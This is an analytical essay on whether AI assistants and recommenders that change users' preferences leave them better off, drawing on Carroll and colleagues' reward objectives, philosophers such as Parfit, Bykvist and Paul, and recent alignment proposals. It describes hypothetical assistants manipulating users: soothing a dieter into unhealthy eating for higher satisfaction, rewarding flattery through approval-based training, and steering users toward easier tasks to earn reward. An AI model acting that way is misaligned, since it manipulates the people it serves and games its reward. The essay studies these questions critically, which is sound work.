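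The companies that run these services could answer many of the remaining questions by keeping a random group of users on an unchanged version for a year and seeing whether they come to want different things from other users. Outsiders can't do this without a company's cooperation, which is why Liu and colleagues had to build an imitation of YouTube. Even when a company runs a long experiment, it may record only use of its own product. To learn whether a listener's taste has changed, and not just what she plays on its service, it would have to ask her or find out what she plays elsewhere.

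### Which changes are shown, plausible or untested

The best evidence of change over time concerns habit. People who were temporarily paid to use social media less kept using it less after the payments stopped, so past use seems to affect how much people want to use it later. This result is about social media in 2020, and it doesn't establish how much of the habit came from recommendation algorithms rather than friends' messages or boredom.

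The chatbot trials show that design can change what people say they want or expect while they are using a chatbot or soon afterwards. People who used friendly models were sadder to stop and more interested in AI companionship than people who used cold ones. Agreeable models reduced people's preference for advice from friends and family and made them less willing to make up after a quarrel. These effects are mostly small, and they come from comparing kinds of chatbot with each other rather than with not using one.

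Agreeable assistants could plausibly make people more demanding of their friends in a lasting way. The finding on social satisfaction supports this, but it comes from one exploratory measure in one three-week trial. Friendly chatbots could also plausibly lead a minority of people to want the chatbots more while liking them less. Given the experiments, a short session is unlikely to have a large effect on political opinion, but a small effect that accumulates remains possible.

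None of these studies tests whether using a recommender for several years can give someone a new taste that she keeps after leaving the service. They also don't test whether a desire for AI companionship survives a few months without a chatbot, or what happens to children who grow up with one. That last question would be especially hard to answer because researchers would have no earlier period to compare with, as is the case with people poor since birth.

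## Should the earlier or the later self judge the change?

If a year-long experiment showed that an assistant had changed what its users want, we would still have to decide whether the change was good for them. A user might give one answer before the change and the opposite answer after it.

Carroll and colleagues open their paper with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it overrides her current request, but if it obeys, it defeats the purpose of her first request, which was to block requests like this one.

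So far, the assistant hasn't changed Alice. In the second version of the story, its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice goes back to eating badly, feels no guilt, and is truly satisfied. The later Alice approves of this, but the earlier Alice would have been horrified and might have called the soothing manipulative.

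It isn't obvious whether to believe the earlier or the later Alice. The later Alice has to live with the result, but the assistant helped to produce the standards she judges it by. The earlier Alice formed her view before the assistant began to soothe her, but she may have been too anxious. Most of us have talked a friend out of an excessive worry and thought we were doing them a favour.

### Eight rules for whose preferences count

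Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers could give an assistant. Each objective adds up scores for what the assistant does over a period, or compares such totals. The objectives differ mainly in which version of the user gives the scores.

| Objective | Who judges | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Alice as she is at each step | Rewards influence that makes her easier to satisfy |
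| Final reward | Alice as she is at the end | Rewards influence even more, because her earlier objections never count |
| Initial reward | Alice as she was at the start | Locks in old preferences, and can reward influence as well |
| Natural shifts reward | Alice as she would have been at each step without the assistant | Gives up on helping her change for the better, and can still reward influence |
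| Constrained real-time reward | Alice as she is at each step, but the assistant must leave her preferences to develop as they would have without it | Permits almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Alice as she is now, ignoring all later steps | Rewards influence that pays off immediately, and makes the assistant less capable |
| Privileged reward | The version of Alice whom the developers consider the right judge, such as an idealised one | Requires someone to choose that version, and can still reward influence |
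| ParetoUD | Every version of Alice that could come about, none of whom may rank the assistant's behaviour below doing nothing | Often permits almost nothing |

Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chat assistants resembles the final-reward rule, because raters judge an answer after reading it. By then, an answer that flatters them or hides something from them has already affected how they score it.

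Relying on the earlier self avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose developers learn what a man wants at the start of therapy and train a chatbot to satisfy those preferences. If he approves of an unhealthy way of thinking, the chatbot will encourage it, even if he would eventually have questioned it on his own. Asking him again every few months may not help, because the chatbot may have kept his preferences from changing.

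The natural-shifts rule lets people change, but only as they would have changed anyway. If Alice would have abandoned her diet within a month without help, the rule favours ordering her the fast food from the second month. But she wanted an assistant because she didn't trust herself to keep to the diet.

An idealised Alice, who knows all the facts and reasons perfectly, seems a better judge than any of these, but nobody can put the real Alice into that state and ask her what she wants. Even full information may not settle the matter. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) argues that what a fully informed person wants still depends on her personality, which a big change also alters. We could stipulate that an ideal self wants only what is objectively worth wanting, but then her desires would not help us judge the change, because we would have to know what is worth wanting before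 we could say what she wants.

### Is unanimity safe?

ParetoUD requires agreement among a person's possible selves. If several policies meet this requirement, the assistant must use one that can't be made better for one self without being made worse for another. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all think staying stuck is the worst outcome, so ParetoUD allows the assistant to encourage either career.

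Agreement is usually harder to get. In the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

The rule can also select a policy that works by frightening someone. In an example that Carroll and colleagues admit is implausible, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three units and drinks two. Each possible Charlie prefers drinking two units to drinking one, and ParetoUD selects this policy. But Charlie's own score for his day falls from −1 to −5, because he is now anxious and still thinks he drinks too little. The rule doesn't account for this because the anxious Charlie is anxious whichever policy he considers, so his anxiety doesn't affect how he ranks them.

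### The poet who dislikes being a poet

Satisfying an earlier preference can also require changing the person who had it. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start, but he would then become a poet and find that he dislikes the life.

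If the earlier Derek is the judge, the assistant should turn him into a poet and keep encouraging him forever. He would then score his own life at −10 at every step. The earlier Derek wanted to write whether or not he enjoyed it, so we can't say that he merely misjudged how much he would enjoy poetry.

The natural-shifts and myopic rules also make Derek a poet. More strangely, the final-reward rule requires the assistant to keep him writing until the last step and then stop encouraging him. He then gives up poetry, regains his old ambition, and looks back with approval on years he disliked at the time.

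An AI following the real-time rule leaves Derek alone, which seems right, but turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Under the initial-reward rule, it protects Bob but makes Derek miserable. Under either of the two most cautious rules, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, it leaves both men alone. Those two rules would also stop the exercise app from nudging the tired woman, whose case has the same numbers as Bob's.

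Many people would want to protect Bob but nudge Alice, and no rule based only on the numbers can do both. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers can't avoid judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. They also suggest letting people score changes in their own preferences. Alice could then object to the soothing as well as to the food it leads her to order.

### Does a past desire still count?

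In Parfit's original example, the poet wanted for years to write poetry more than anything else, and then simply lost all interest. Parfit found it hard to believe that this man has a strong reason to start writing poems. Most of us ignore our old ambitions too, and would think it odd for a woman of forty to become an astronaut because she wanted to at nine.

But if past desires never count, anyone who can remove a desire no longer has to satisfy it. The assistant might wrong Alice while it was soothing her, but once it had finished, there would be no grounds for complaint.

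It helps to distinguish, as Parfit does, desires that are conditional on their own persistence from desires that aren't. When a desire is conditional in this way, a person wants something in the future only if she still wants it then. Someone who books a table at a steakhouse for next month doesn't want to be made to eat there if she has become a vegetarian by then. But Bykvist points out that his present desire to be honest and healthy in the future isn't conditional in this way. He wants to be honest and healthy even in a future where he has become dishonest and lazy.

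Alice's wish to eat well is unconditional, since she asked the assistant to refuse her because she expected to want something else. So the assistant can't ignore her wish on the grounds that it has expired. This doesn't show that the assistant should follow her wish, because Derek's ambition was also unconditional, and acting on it made him miserable.

### Letting each self judge its own life

Bykvist proposes that each possible self should judge only the life he would be living. In his main example, a philosopher can teach in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and he will come to prefer whichever he chooses. Bykvist would compare how much the Oxford self favours life in Oxford with how much the Swedish self favours life in Sweden. The better life is the one favoured more by the self who lives it.

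A good argument supports this rule. Suppose a woman could become gloomy and lead one life, or become cheerful and lead another. The gloomy woman would hate both lives equally, and the cheerful woman would love both equally. The cheerful woman surely has the better life, because she loves hers and the gloomy woman hates hers. But neither prefers one life to the other, so if we looked only at which life each prefers, we would have to call the two lives equally good.

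But the rule seems to favour soothing Alice. If she would rate her life 5 as a worried dieter and 8 as a contented eater of fast food, then under the rule the second life is better for her, whatever she thinks of it as a dieter. Bykvist could resist this conclusion because he assumes that the attitudes he counts are already rational and autonomous, but then we need another test for whether the later Alice's contentment meets that standard. He also says his rule doesn't deal with conflicts across time or with the creation and satisfaction of new desires, and Alice's case may involve both.

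Bykvist later extended the idea to different periods of a single life. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, argues against this extension, using an example from Thomas Nagel. A man has an adventurous youth and a quiet old age. When young, he values the adventure at +10 and the quiet at −5. When old, he values the adventure at −3 and the quiet at +7. Bykvist would count only the +10 and the +7, since these are the man's attitudes to the period he is living in at the time.

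Moreno replies that this depends on what the −5 means. A young woman who loves grapes may know that she will dislike them when she is old. She wants grapes now and doesn't mind whether she eats them in old age. If the young man's dislike of quiet is like this, it doesn't conflict with what his older self wants. But he may mind that he will later live quietly. If so, his life already contains something he objects to, and it seems arbitrary to leave that out when we ask how well off he is. Moreno would put his well-being in youth at 10 − 5 = 5. Alice's request was plainly about what she would eat later, so this objection applies to her too.

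### Choosing without knowing who one will become

The philosopher L. A. Paul writes about transformative experiences, which teach a person something she couldn't have learned without having them and can also change what she cares about. Becoming a parent is the standard example. Someone without children can't find out what parenthood will be like for her by asking other parents, and parenthood may change her present preferences. Paul suggests that she can instead ask whether she wants to discover what that life is like and who she will become.

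This makes sense for someone who knows she is facing such a choice. It helps Alice less, because nobody asked her whether she wanted to discover life without health worries. It also offers an assistant no guidance on what to do for a user who hasn't considered the question. But Paul's work counts against always deferring to the earlier self. Tomašev and colleagues draw on it to argue that an assistant that anchors people to their current values may keep them from experiences that would have changed those values.

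The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should choose by a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves. The post *Choosing for Changing Selves* explains why by comparing these selves to a group of people. Future selves deserve some weight because the decision affects them. Past selves may deserve some too, because their sacrifices put the present self in her current position.

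Suppose the earlier Alice values a healthy diet at 10 and fast food at −10, while the later Alice values them at 2 and 8. If both selves get equal weight, the healthy diet scores (10 + 2) / 2 = 6 and fast food scores (−10 + 8) / 2 = −1, so the assistant should keep refusing. Fast food would score higher only if the later Alice had more than about 77% of the weight.

This seems a sensible compromise, but the assistant can influence the scores. If it could make the later Alice value fast food at 30, the average for fast food would rise to 10 and beat the healthy diet. The weights therefore protect the earlier Alice only against mild influence. Averaging also requires some way to compare one self's scores with another's, and Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute whether this is possible.

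### When the influence produces the approval

The most natural test is to ask people afterwards whether they are glad of the change. Some defenders of nudges, which steer people towards a choice without forbidding the others, use a version of this test when they say that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own standards. Pettigrew reports that Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a problem with this in 2019. If a nudge leads to an experience that changes someone's values, she may later approve of the nudge only because her values have changed.

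Approval is evidence that a change was good only if people are less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose 90% of people approve of changes that were good for them, and 30% approve of changes that were bad for them. Approval is then three times as likely after a good change, so it is fairly useful evidence. But if an assistant is so soothing that 90% of people approve of the bad changes too, approval is not evidence either way. Training an assistant on approval tends to increase approval of bad changes, because the training rewards approval equally whether the change was good or bad.

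This doesn't show that the later Alice is wrong, and we shouldn't ignore people whenever something has influenced their standards. A wellness app could have frightened the earlier Alice into dieting and taught her to be disgusted by chips. Her horror at her later self would then be no better evidence than the later Alice's approval. We need conditions in which people would be likely to notice if a change had been bad for them.

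### Asking again under better conditions

One option is to ask the person after some time away from the system. Suppose Alice stops using the assistant for three months, and a friend then asks whether she is glad she stopped worrying about food. If her worries came back within a week, her earlier approval of the change probably depended on using the assistant.

But time away shows only whether a change lasts, and a bad habit can last after its cause is gone. A good change can also fade without support. A man whose confidence depends on weekly therapy may lose it when his therapist goes on holiday, but that doesn't mean he was better off without it.

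We could also tell Alice what caused her to change. She would learn that the assistant was trained with rewards for satisfying her, and that soothing her earned more reward than encouraging her to eat well. If she felt tricked, she would no longer approve of the change, and her earlier approval would have failed the test for hidden influences that Colburn's independence condition requires. She should also learn what the diet has done to her blood pressure, preferably from her doctor, because the assistant might soften the news.

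Disclosure works best against false beliefs. If the assistant persuaded Alice that fast food was harmless, the blood pressure reading may change her mind. But the assistant may instead have taught her not to care much about her health. She could then agree that it caused the reading and still choose fast food.

Offering alternatives might reveal more. When Alice says she is glad of the change, she is presumably comparing her present life with her earlier one, when she worried about every meal. She may just be glad that she no longer worries. Suppose her doctor helped her spend a month eating healthy food she liked, without lecturing her. If she preferred that month to both her old life and her present one, then what she had approved of was being free of worry rather than eating burgers.

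A trial like this has its own problems. Alice would judge the month by tastes that the assistant has already altered, and the month might alter them again. Someone also has to choose the alternatives, and if the assistant chose them, it could make fast food look good by offering her only bland ones. Some changes, such as becoming a parent, can't be tried for a month and then reversed.

The three tests together would catch a good deal of influence that a single question at the end would miss. But a person would still pass if their new outlook lasts, they know where it came from, and they have no interest in living differently. The wife whose upbringing taught her to want to obey might be one example. Asking such a person again, however carefully, is unlikely to change the answer.

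Alice probably isn't such a person. Even if she no longer cares about eating well for its own sake, she may want to walk up stairs without getting out of breath, or to be alive when her children are grown. If her diet makes either less likely, she has a reason to object to what the assistant did, based on what she wants now rather than what she used to want.

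## When a desire the system helped create benefits the user

Any system that serves someone for years will change some of what she wants, whether or not its designers intend it. Even an assistant that never mentioned Alice's health would have affected how often she thought about it. Four recent proposals are therefore attempts to work out which kinds of influence are acceptable, given that some influence will happen.

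### Limits, options, roles and reasons

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, want designers to govern the course that a person's preferences take. A system would still try to improve her well-being, as far as it can estimate it, but only in ways that meet five constraints:

- It doesn't create too much conflict between her passing wants, practical goals, commitments and values.
- Looking back at the end, she doesn't regret how things went.
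- Her preferences don't move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline.
- Factual mistakes that affect what she wants don't get worse.
- When the system is unsure what she wants, it keeps her options open.

The limit on how far preferences move is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose pupils rate their interest in maths out of 10 in each of four terms. With a good human tutor, the average goes 3, 4, 5, 6. With an AI tutor, it goes 3, 5, 7, 9. The gaps between the two are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, so the AI tutor is acceptable if the designers allow a total of 8. But if the baseline is no tutor, where interest would have stayed at 3, the gaps add up to 12 and the same AI tutor is over the limit. Kanwal and Tran expect the right baseline to vary, and suggest a human tutor as a possible standard in education.

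The sum also doesn't show whether an AI tutor left interest higher or lower than the human tutor did. An AI tutor that left interest at 3 all year would be 6 points away from the human tutor, the same distance as the one that raised it to 9.

Alice's case shows a bigger weakness, since the soothed Alice looks back with no regrets. She also has less inner conflict, because no longer caring about her health ends the clash with her taste for burgers as effectively as a better diet would. The other constraints might still protect her, but Kanwal and Tran leave others to set the baseline, the measure of distance and the limits.

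Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, focuses more on a person's situation than on how her preferences developed. The paper imagines an economy in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a large share of valuable cognitive work, has made such work abundant. What people buy would then be a poor guide to what is good for them, partly because AI systems could become very effective at satisfying wants they had helped to create. Ruan would measure value by how much a system adds to people's lasting capabilities. He also considers whether people have real options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, and can still revise their goals. The more power a system has over preferences, the more Ruan wants disclosure, reversibility and measures of well-being that are independent of the system.

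Alice's assistant fails these conditions, since she doesn't understand what it has done to her. But the conditions are vague about how much understanding or freedom is enough, and a child learning to read doesn't have much of either. Companies could also game any measure of the conditions, as Ruan accepts. For example, a firm might offer one-click cancellation while making its users dread cancelling.

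In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI alignment should stop treating preferences as its target. When someone's wants change through drift or adaptation, the new ones may be no better informed than the old ones, so it isn't clear which an assistant should serve. They propose instead that each system should follow standards suited to its role. A good assistant admits that it may not know what the user wants, leaves hard choices to her, respects the values behind her requests and takes other people into account. It lets her values change in "normatively acceptable" ways, without manipulating or restricting them.

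Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe an incentive to steer users towards easier requests. Suppose a writing assistant earns 9 points for a business letter and 5 for a poem. If a user asks for five of each, it earns 70 points, but if it can talk her into ten letters, it earns 90. They suggest building systems that rank good poems above bad ones, and good letters above bad ones, but don't rank letters against poems. Such a system would have no incentive to talk her out of poetry. They acknowledge that it is still unclear how to build this at scale.

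The role-based proposal relies on the term "normatively acceptable", which is what we need to define. Roles help most when people already agree on what they require, as they roughly do for tutors. A companion app might be a friend, a therapist or a toy. Friends come to need each other, whereas a good therapist usually tries to become unnecessary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society has to decide such questions collectively. Levine, Franklin and colleagues, in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, similarly suggest that AI systems could work out which rules people would agree to. But people's agreement may also reflect desires that earlier AI systems helped create.

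In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that a list of preferences records what someone picks but not why, so it can't distinguish a value from an addiction or a fad. They want AI systems to use richer models that include the reasons for a value and its links to other values. A change in someone's values could then count as an improvement if it corrected an omission or resolved a conflict. For instance, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to care about respect for the person she is talking to, which explains when each matters.

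In one study, a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some at first wanted it to cite the Bible against abortion, but on reflection they paid attention to things like whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which values were wiser to follow in which situations, and 89% of a representative sample of Americans thought both the process and the result were fair.

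This is encouraging, but people's approval of the process doesn't show that the interviewer didn't influence their values. Edelman and colleagues say it is still an open question how to tell real moral help from subtle manipulation, and they call this kind of approach "still mostly theoretical". The approach is also less useful when someone acquires a new taste, because it deliberately separates tastes from values.

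### Five people and six tests

Five imagined users show how far the various positions agree.

Marta's music service starts adding jazz to her playlists because she once let a saxophone solo play to the end. A year later, she buys records and spends Thursdays at a jazz club. Idris, who is fourteen, has always disliked maths. His school's AI tutor gives him puzzles he can only just solve, and by the summer he is doing problems from a library book for fun. Joel opens a video feed about eighty times a day, often while someone is talking to him, though most of the clips bore him.

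Wanda, a widow, gets a companion app for the evenings. After a year, she panics when it is offline, and she rarely rings her sister. Greta used to write the village newsletter by herself. Now an assistant drafts it from her notes, and she no longer wants to write anything without help.

Colburn would ask whether each of them could learn what caused the desire and still keep it. Sen and Nussbaum would ask what has happened to their capabilities. We can also ask whether they approved beforehand, and whether they approve after time away from the system. Heathwood and the hedonists would ask whether they enjoy what they now want. Both Ruan's conditions and the features of good teaching give us reason to ask whether they can leave easily.

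The verdicts in the table are the author's own application of these tests, not experimental findings.

| Test | Marta (jazz) | Idris (maths) | Joel (video feed) | Wanda (companion app) | Greta (writing assistant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could know the cause and keep the desire | Yes | Yes | Keeps the urge but disowns it | Probably | Probably |
| Keeps or gains capabilities | Small gain | Large gain | Loses some control of his attention | Gains company, may lose her sister | Publishes more, writes less well alone |
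| Approved beforehand | Nobody asked her | No | No | Approved of company, not of needing it | Approved of help, not of losing the wish to write |
| Approves after time away | Yes | Yes | No | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Enjoys it as well as wanting it | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Mostly | Enjoys the finished newsletter |
| Can leave cheaply | Yes | Yes | In theory | No | Only after practice |
| **Better off?** | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on what the app replaced | Depends on why she wrote |

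Marta and Joel are the easy cases. Joel has read about how feeds hold people's attention but still reaches for his phone, much as a smoker can know how nicotine works and still crave a cigarette. He would rather not have the urge.

Idris passes every test except that he wouldn't have approved of the change beforehand. If someone had offered to make him love maths, he would have refused, because he thought people who loved it were odd. But he now understands more maths, enjoys it, and could carry on with his library book if the school cancelled the tutor. If a new desire could benefit people only when they would have approved of it beforehand, a good deal of education would not count as a benefit.

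Wanda enjoys the app but would find it hard to leave. Leaving her husband would have been hard too, and nobody would call that marriage bad for her for that reason. But the app is controlled by a company that can raise its price, change its personality or discontinue it. Whether the app has made her better off depends mostly on what it replaced. If it fills evenings she would have spent alone, the attachment may be worth having even if it is hard to give up. If it replaced her sister, she has lost someone who could visit her in hospital. In that case, Ruan would count the company's profit as partly a transfer, because it comes from moving attention from a family to a paid product. The chatbot trials don't show which outcome is more common.

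Greta is the most like the fox. She is out of practice and now finds writing alone hard, which helps explain why she no longer wants to do it and says she never much liked it. A short break from the assistant could mislead her, because after two weeks she would still be writing badly and would probably conclude that she was right to stop writing alone. She would need enough time to become fluent again.

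Even then, it would matter why Greta used to write the newsletter. People with washing machines have no wish to scrub shirts by hand, and nobody thinks they are worse off. If the newsletter was a chore, she may have lost little. But if writing was how she worked out what she thought of the parish council's plans, she has lost a way of forming her opinions, and the newsletter's readers won't notice.

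### Better off, but wrongly changed

The change could benefit Marta even if the company had no right to make it. Suppose the company chose jazz because its jazz recordings carry low royalties, and told users that their playlists reflected only their own tastes. She still loves jazz, and taking it away would harm her, but the company misled her to cut its costs. Similarly, a woman can object to a friend reading her diary to choose her birthday present, even if the present is perfect.

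A company can also leave someone worse off while doing little wrong. Greta's assistant might have come with a clear warning that daily users tend to stop writing alone, and a setting that had her write the first draft herself. If she understood the warning and used it anyway, her loss wouldn't show that the company had wronged her.

The user's capabilities, enjoyment and approval after time away mainly bear on whether she is better off. Her prior approval and the provider's openness about what caused the desire bear more on whether the provider was entitled to influence her. Being able to leave easily matters to both questions, because it limits how long a bad change lasts and gives her some say in whether the influence continues.

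The role-based proposal helps most here. Changing what pupils want is part of a tutor's job, and Idris's parents and school can authorise it on his behalf, but they haven't authorised the tutor to make him want its company more than he wants to do mathematics. If Marta had pressed a "surprise me" button, she would have given the service permission to broaden her tastes, but not to steer them secretly towards whatever was cheapest. Joel agreed to watch videos, but nobody could reasonably take that as agreement to a habit he can't control.

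Marta's being glad later doesn't mean she gave permission, just as Ruth's contentment with not flying doesn't justify the airline's rule. It is also easier to check whether a company was entitled to act as it did than whether its users benefited. A regulator could find out this month whether a company discloses its aims and lets people cancel, but learning whether its users are better off might take years.

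### Is there an uninfluenced user to compare with?

All these verdicts compare the user with how she would otherwise have been. But nobody knows what Joel or Wanda would want if no system had influenced them. Friends, radio stations and rival apps shape people's wants too. Even asking them may change the answer. Kanwal and Tran point to research in which stated preferences varied with whether researchers asked people to choose, rate or price the options. One might conclude that we can never say whether a company has changed someone for better or worse.

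But the comparison only requires something else the company could have done, not an untouched person. Joel seems worse off than he would have been with a feed that stopped after twenty minutes, a feed that showed posts in chronological order, or no feed at all. When every plausible baseline leads to the same conclusion, we don't have to choose between them.

Wanda's verdict does depend on the baseline. She may be better off than she would have been alone, but worse off than with an app that also encouraged her to ring her sister. The second comparison seems more relevant to judging the company if it could have built that app. We would need the first comparison to decide whether to ban companion apps.

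Some baselines are too lenient. If every video feed builds the same habit, Joel's will look harmless next to its competitors. A comparison with no intervention can also be a poor standard. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that it isn't enough when someone's preferences already involve addiction or reflect discrimination, and that she may then need help to change course.

### Are the designers being paternalistic?

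A designer who uses these tests has to judge that Idris's love of maths is worth encouraging and Joel's checking habit is not. Nussbaum's critics objected to a professor making similar judgments in her list of capabilities. A designer has more power than a professor because the designer can act on those judgments in millions of homes without telling anyone.

Ruan replies that satisfying preferences isn't neutral either, because it favours whatever people's existing resources and institutions have led them to want. On this view, the choice is between value judgements that people can see and contest and ones that companies make in private. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks maximising Joel's viewing time involves no judgement about what is good for him, but it doesn't show that designers judge well. Ruan also thinks the more consequential a system is, the less legitimate it is for its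 developer alone to define value.

A designer who doubts that a desire is good for people can often stop encouraging it without preventing them from acting on it. A company that stops training its feed to strengthen Joel's habit doesn't override his wishes, since he never wanted the habit. Nor does it override them by letting him set his own daily limit, as Allcott and colleagues let participants do in their experiment. Locking Wanda out of her app after an hour, however, would be paternalistic, because she wants to keep talking.

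Sometimes a system has to encourage something, as Idris's tutor does whenever it chooses a puzzle. Edelman and colleagues hope to avoid imposing particular values by specifying only what a value is like, much as a grammar limits how sentences are built but not what people say with them. But even this isn't entirely neutral. One version of their approach excludes acquiring wealth because it is only a means to other things, though a miser values wealth for its own sake.

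Designers could instead let users help set the standards, as Khader does with women in development projects. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites research in which historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules that differed from those of AI developers. This suggests that developers can't simply guess what such groups would want. But Li warns that taking part burdens communities, and that those with fewer ways to organise may end up with worse standards, which could increase existing inequalities.

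It also matters when the company asks Wanda, because once she has come to need the app, she may be afraid of losing it. The company could ask her when she signs up whether she would want the app to point it out if she stops ringing her sister. If she said no, a designer who had the app do it anyway would be acting paternalistically.
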